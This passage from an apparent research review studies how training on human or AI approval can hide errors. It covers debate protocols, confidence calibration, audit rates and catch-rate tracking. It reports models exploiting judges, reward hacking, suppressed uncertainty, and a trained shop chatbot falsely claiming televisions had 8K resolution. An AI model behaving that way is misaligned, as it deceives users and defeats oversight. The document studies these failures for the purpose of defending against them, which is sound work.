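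Judges can do better than this if they check each reported fault before rejecting an output and can tell real faults from invented ones. But if developers reward the critic for convincing people, the invented faults that remain after training will be the ones reviewers can't refute, just as training on approval leaves errors that reviewers miss. Developers who know the correct answers can avoid this by rewarding the critic only for real faults.

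### Training the adviser against the check

Few of these experiments trained the adviser on approval from judges using the protocol being tested. Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Recchia and colleagues used existing models without further training. Khan and colleagues selected the best of 16 arguments for persuasiveness, which can make any given argument at most 16 times as likely as it was without selection. Training has no such limit, and it can teach a model habits that it applies to every question.

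An invented example shows how this could make a protocol look better than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs are correct, 15 contain an error that an opponent can easily expose, and 15 contain one that is hard to expose. A judge who hears only the adviser catches 40% of the easily exposed errors and 20% of the others, while a judge who hears a debate catches 90% and 30%. Judges accept every correct output, and developers run one round of selection with each protocol.

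| | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate before training | 30% | 60% |
| Catch rate after one round | 29% | 38% |
| Missed errors per 100 outputs before training | 21 | 12 |
| Missed errors per 100 outputs after one round | 16.5 | 9.1 |

Debate is better throughout, and training reduces the number of missed errors under both protocols. But debate's advantage in catch rate shrinks from 30 percentage points to 9, for the same reason the catch rate fell in Case A. Someone relying on the 60% catch rate measured before training would expect about 6 missed errors per 100 outputs afterwards, but there would be 9. The example leaves out changes in the debaters. Training could make the honest side better at exposing errors, as Khan and colleagues' results suggest it might, or make the other side better at hiding them.

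Some recent work does train models this way, with AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters using a weaker AI judge, and the debaters became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closest to the missing test. In it, one model offers a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that debate training reduces exploitation of the judge, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback.

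These results make it more plausible that debate would hold up under training, but AI judges and people have different weaknesses. A model might learn to exploit an AI judge's preference for whichever argument comes first, and need a different tactic with people. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which shows that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors and that a more diverse jury might reduce this risk.

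A direct test could extend Wen and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would give two copies of a model the same amount of training, one on people's approval of its arguments when it argues alone and the other on people's verdicts after a debate. New judges would then use both protocols on questions with known answers, and the researchers would compare catch rates and missed errors with those from before the training. The models and judges would need enough information to settle the questions, or the test would repeat the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found. Collecting enough human verdicts would be expensive. A reward model trained on a smaller number could replace the judges during training, but people would still have to do the final judging.

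## How can trust be calibrated when people's verdicts also train the system?

People can match their trust to a system's reliability only if they have good evidence of how reliable it is. Designers usually show how often the system has been right, or how confident it is in each answer. If this evidence comes from people's approval, it can make a system look more reliable than it is, especially where errors are hard to catch.

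### A track record made of approvals

Suppose users accept 90 of a system's last 100 answers, and an expert who had no part in training it then checks all 100:

| | Users accept | Users reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Judged by the approval record, the system appears 90% reliable, but only 80% of its answers are correct. The record counts the 14 errors that users missed as successes. It also counts four correct answers as failures because users rejected them, which offsets part of the overstatement.

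Anyone who knows how often users accept correct and wrong answers can work back to the accuracy:

accuracy = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (approval rate for correct answers − false positive rate).

Here that gives (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70), or 80%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. But the correction fails if training changes the rates at which users accept right and wrong answers. Suppose accuracy stays at 80% after further training, while users come to accept 17 of the 20 wrong answers. Approval rises to 93%, and a developer who still uses the old rates will calculate an accuracy of 92%, a false 12-point gain that arises because users catch fewer errors.

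A more useful record would include only independently checked answers, for example "An expert checked 30 of the last 500 answers and found 24 correct". With so few checks, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, so the display should show that range. The 30 answers also have to be a random sample. If users chose them, they would mostly pick answers they already doubted, and the record would leave out the errors that had convinced them.

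### Confidence that pleases judges

Training on approval also affects how confident a model sounds, so showing the model's own confidence rating beside each answer may not avoid this problem. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had language models answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models not yet trained on preferences gave a wide range of ratings, while the versions trained on preferences mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

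To find out why, the researchers attached random confidence ratings to existing answers and scored them with reward models. The models consistently gave the same answer a higher score when its confidence rating was high (7 to 10) than when it was low (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in five reward models, most of them close to the best available. The researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models gave wrong answers higher scores without this phrase than with it. Adding it to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on such rewards does better when it leaves out its uncertainty, which deprives users of a warning.

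Both groups proposed remedies. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on answers people had preferred and low confidence on answers they had rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced one model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and slightly improved its accuracy. The method does not need an answer key because it treats people's preferences as the standard. But if people preferred a subtly wrong answer, the reward model learns to favour stating it confidently.

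Fein and colleagues instead found the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score direct answers higher on questions they judged correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The correction therefore let the models use information they already had, but it could not add information about which answers were right. The same technique was much less effective against sycophancy.

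### Confidence scored against outcomes

Developers can instead score a model's confidence against the correct answer. A *scoring rule* turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if stating the true probability of being right always gives the best average score, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability always gives a worse one.

The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty of (x − o)², where x is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

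p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when x equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Rules that look just as reasonable can encourage a model to overstate its confidence. If the penalty is the absolute difference between x and o, the same model receives an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two confidence rewards proposed that year are not proper, so they do not necessarily encourage calibration.

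Payments to human judges can have the same flaw. Wen and colleagues paid their programming judges $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by guessing with full confidence, $3 by guessing with 75% confidence, and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers had deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warned against treating the ratings as true probabilities. A model trained to match such ratings could learn the judges' exaggerated confidence along with their knowledge.

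In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. Without the point for correctness, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With the point, a model that gives an answer with probability p of being right, and states that probability as its confidence, earns an average of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users who require different levels of confidence before they rely on an answer.

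Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained another version on mathematics. For comparison, they also trained versions that earned a reward only for correct answers. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence:

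| | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, with confidence reward | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, with confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, after training on reading | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The comparison models were rewarded for correct answers rather than approval, but they were still badly overconfident. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty would have a calibration error of 0.37. Rewarding correctness alone can produce this overconfidence because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer. Rewarding correctness is therefore not enough for a useful confidence display unless the reward also covers the model's stated confidence.

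The average gap of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks, shown in the last row, is too large for users to take the stated confidence at face value. Good calibration also doesn't mean that a model can tell which of its answers are wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer to reading questions, the model was more confident in the right one only about 69% of the time.

A proper scoring rule also makes a model predict whatever outcome developers score it against. If they used approval as the outcome in Case B, a perfectly calibrated model would state 90% confidence in subtly wrong answers and 80% in correct ones. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) raises a similar objection to an earlier method that matched confidence to people's preference ratings. It instead uses a proper scoring rule with answers checked for correctness.

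### How many outputs need checking?

Checking every output against the truth is often too expensive, but the discussion of checklists showed that in Case B, accurate checks on a random share of just over 1/11 (about 9%) make training favour correct outputs. More generally, suppose judges approve wrong outputs more often than correct ones by a gap g, and developers audit a random share q, replacing the judges' verdicts with perfectly accurate grades. The audits add q to the approval rate of correct outputs minus that of wrong ones, and the remaining verdicts subtract g(1 − q), so training favours correct outputs when q exceeds g / (1 + g).

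In Case B, auditing just over 1/11 of the outputs has little effect per round. At a 10% audit rate, approval is 82% for correct outputs and 81% for subtly wrong ones, and it takes about 56 rounds of selection to double the ratio of correct to subtly wrong outputs. At 20%, it takes fewer than five.

The calculation assumes that audits are always right. If audits approve correct outputs more often than wrong ones by a margin J, the threshold becomes g / (g + J). An audit that approves every correct output but also half of the subtly wrong ones has a J of 0.5, which raises the threshold in Case B from 9% to 17%. If audits can't tell correct outputs from subtly wrong ones at all, no amount of auditing will help.

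*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that AI judges can accept wrong solutions and that checkers with fixed rules can reject correct ones. Training can tolerate a fair amount of such error. In one set of runs, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied how often a checker accepted wrong programs and rejected correct ones. The best score on program tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, where the checker's verdict is no better than a coin toss. Raising the error rates from 5% to 30% therefore lowered the score by only about a fifth as much as raising them to 50%. However, these errors were random, while the errors in Case B are concentrated on the most convincing outputs.

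Developers can also get more from each audit by penalising the errors they find. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies models that had learned to exploit a weak automatic check, and uses a small number of stronger checks to correct them. If a pass earns one point and a failure earns none, its method gives minus one to an exploit that the stronger check catches. Applying the same penalty to every audited error in Case B lowers the threshold from 1/11 to 1/21, or about 5%. Rentschler and Roberts may have needed the true answers to only 1% of their problems partly because they also used a heavy penalty. Their logarithmic reward becomes very negative when an evaluator who has seen the answer is nearly certain that a solution is wrong.

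*Audit Where Hacks Pay* also recommends starting with the tasks where undetected cheating would earn the most reward. Its training method compares several answers to the same problem, so a cheating answer gains most when few of the others pass. Targeted audits can be combined with random ones as long as every type of task has a real chance of being audited. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives another reason to target audits. Training on its imperfect program tests did no measurable harm on average, but close to half of the reward given to programs the tests should have rejected went to programs with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated in tasks that developers could have identified beforehand.

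The experiments so far support auditing only under favourable conditions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tried three audit rates on a very small language model, and all three increased correct answers and reduced cheating in every run. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* used somewhat larger models and two types of task, but followed each run for only 40 training steps, so the cheating might return later. Its stronger checks were also inexpensive and reliable, whereas expert checks of legal or medical answers are expensive and not always reliable.

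On some tasks, developers cannot get the correct answers when they need them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that research on such tasks use two substitutes: problems that an expert finds easy to judge but a non-expert finds hard, and research projects that finished too recently for the model to have learned the results. Both provide correct answers to practise on, but it is hard to check whether the lessons carry over to questions nobody can yet answer.

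### Truth as a reward and truth as a measurement

Developers can use correct answers to reward a model or to measure how well people judge it, but they shouldn't use the same answers for both. Suppose an expert checks 1,000 lease summaries. Using all 1,000 results as rewards will probably improve the model, but developers will learn little from its later performance on those leases about how it does on others. If they keep 300 results out of training, they have fewer to train on but can test whether the other 700 helped.

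In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, the researchers based their decisions on measures of cheating and correctness during training, which did not show that the length of the model's answers was also changing. That change appeared in the records of answer length and in tests on problems kept out of training. Audits reward what the auditors measure, so developers need separate measurements to find out what else has changed.

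Many kinds of evidence become less informative once training rewards them. For example, a model's written reasoning might reveal that it guessed an answer. If graders reward reasoning that looks careful, training will favour it whether or not it led to the answer, and readers will find guesses harder to spot. OpenAI said in September 2026 that graders do not see the model's reasoning during training, which removes the direct reward for making it look good. Training may still affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so habits rewarded in answers can carry over.

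The same caution applies to held-out questions with known answers. Each time developers test several versions and keep the one that scores best, they select for whatever suits those particular questions. A few such choices do little harm, but after many, developers need new questions.

### Asking people after they know what happened

Sometimes the consequences of an answer show whether it was right, without the need for an expert. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people rate advice after learning how it turned out. They trained chatbots to advise customers in an online shop. Only the chatbot had a table of each product's features, so a customer who needed an 8K television had to rely on its answers. The researchers scored each decision as −1 if the customer bought something that lacked the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase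 scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

During the chatbot's training, a large language model played the customers. When these simulated customers rated conversations as soon as they ended, satisfaction rose throughout training, while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. When the simulated customers gave their ratings after learning the outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and true value rose together. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Exaggeration has much less effect on the rating if the customer already knows that the television isn't 8K.

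The researchers then had 200 people use one of two chatbots, trained on either immediate or later ratings:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows each chatbot's track record of approvals, and by that measure the two look equally good. People's immediate ratings were correlated with the true value of their decisions for the chatbot trained on later ratings, but not for the other. Training on later ratings therefore gave people better advice and made their first impressions more informative, so they had a better basis for deciding how much to trust the chatbot.

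This evidence is encouraging, and it comes from real people as well as simulations. But the shop was an easy case, because each customer had one clear requirement and the outcome was available immediately. Even there, some mistakes stayed hidden because people who bought nothing received no further information. A chatbot that talked someone out of a suitable purchase would not have been rated worse for it.

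Many consequences of advice come much later. A tenant given a wrong summary of a break clause may discover the error only when they try to leave, and won't find out at all if they never try. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck, which averages out over ratings of many similar cases but not over ratings of a few important decisions.

Liang and colleagues deal with delay by simulating the outcome. They argue that even an imperfect simulation removes the incentive to raise false expectations, because what the chatbot tells the customer cannot influence what happens in the simulation. Training could still favour advice that the simulation wrongly predicts will turn out well. They acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

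### Audits of people who adapt

Tax authorities and financial auditors have long had to check people who adapt to the checks. Game theorists study this in *inspection games*, in which an inspector chooses how often to check and another party chooses whether to comply. Suppose a taxpayer can save $1,000 by hiding income but will have to pay the tax and a $4,000 fine if an audit reveals it. Hiding the income saves money on average only if the chance of an audit is below 20%. If the authority audits everyone, almost nobody cheats and most audits find nothing. The authority is then tempted to audit less, which makes cheating worthwhile again. In the usual solution, both sides therefore act unpredictably.

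The comparison with tax audits supports random audits and explains why penalties reduce the number needed, but it fails in three respects. First, taxpayers can respond to an announced audit rate before any audit takes place, whereas selection changes a model only through the grades it receives. A threat of audits that developers never carry out would therefore not remove approval-selected errors. Second, taxpayers usually know their own income and can decide to report it, but a model may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong. A penalty then helps only if the model sometimes produces a better answer for training to favour. Third, tax inspectors can often compare a return with records from banks and employers, while a reviewer of a research judgment may have nothing comparable.

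*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) turns this kind of game into a training method. One model, the Hacker, learns to exploit a reward model, and another, the Auditor, learns to tell those exploits from genuine answers by examining the reward model's internal activity. For examples of genuine answers, the researchers used answers that people preferred and also checked them against measures of correctness for each task. Without that check, the Auditor could be trained to treat errors that had fooled people as genuine answers.

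### Tracking the catch rate during training

Developers can check whether people are losing the ability to judge a model by measuring the catch rate at regular points in training. Each time, they have the current version answer questions whose correct answers they have kept out of training, then give judges a mixture of its right and wrong answers without revealing which version wrote them. Planted errors can't replace the model's own, because the test measures how many of its current errors people notice. Wen and colleagues measured the catch rate only before and after training, which shows the size of the change but not when it began.

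The catch rate has to be read together with accuracy. The two constructed cases show why:

| | Case A, at the start | Case A, after one round | Case B, at the start | Case B, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 80% | 96% | 67% | 79% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 88% | 70% | 84% |
| Catch rate | 67% | 34% | 63% | 25% |
| Missed errors per 100 outputs | 10.0 | 8.3 | 11.0 | 12.4 |

In both cases approval and accuracy rise while the catch rate falls by about half or more. But users end up missing fewer errors in Case A and more in Case B. In Case B the number of missed errors rises from the first round, reaching 13.8 after two rounds and 18.4 after five. Accuracy doesn't peak until the second round, so developers who also tracked missed errors would see the problem earlier than if they tracked accuracy alone.

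Developers can also find out why the catch rate is falling by calculating it on questions that every version gets wrong, as Wen and colleagues did for their two versions. If the catch rate falls on all errors but stays level on these questions, the drop probably comes from easy errors disappearing. If it falls on both, the wrong answers have become harder to recognise.

Developers need about 350 wrong answers at each measurement to detect, with reasonable certainty, a fall in judges' catch rate from 70% to 60%. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 7,000 questions to produce that many. When the correct answers are known, a program can often sort the model's answers, so judges need to see only the wrong ones and a similar number of correct ones. If judges start missing more errors, developers can audit a larger share of outputs, give judges more time or better evidence,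 or go back to an earlier version.
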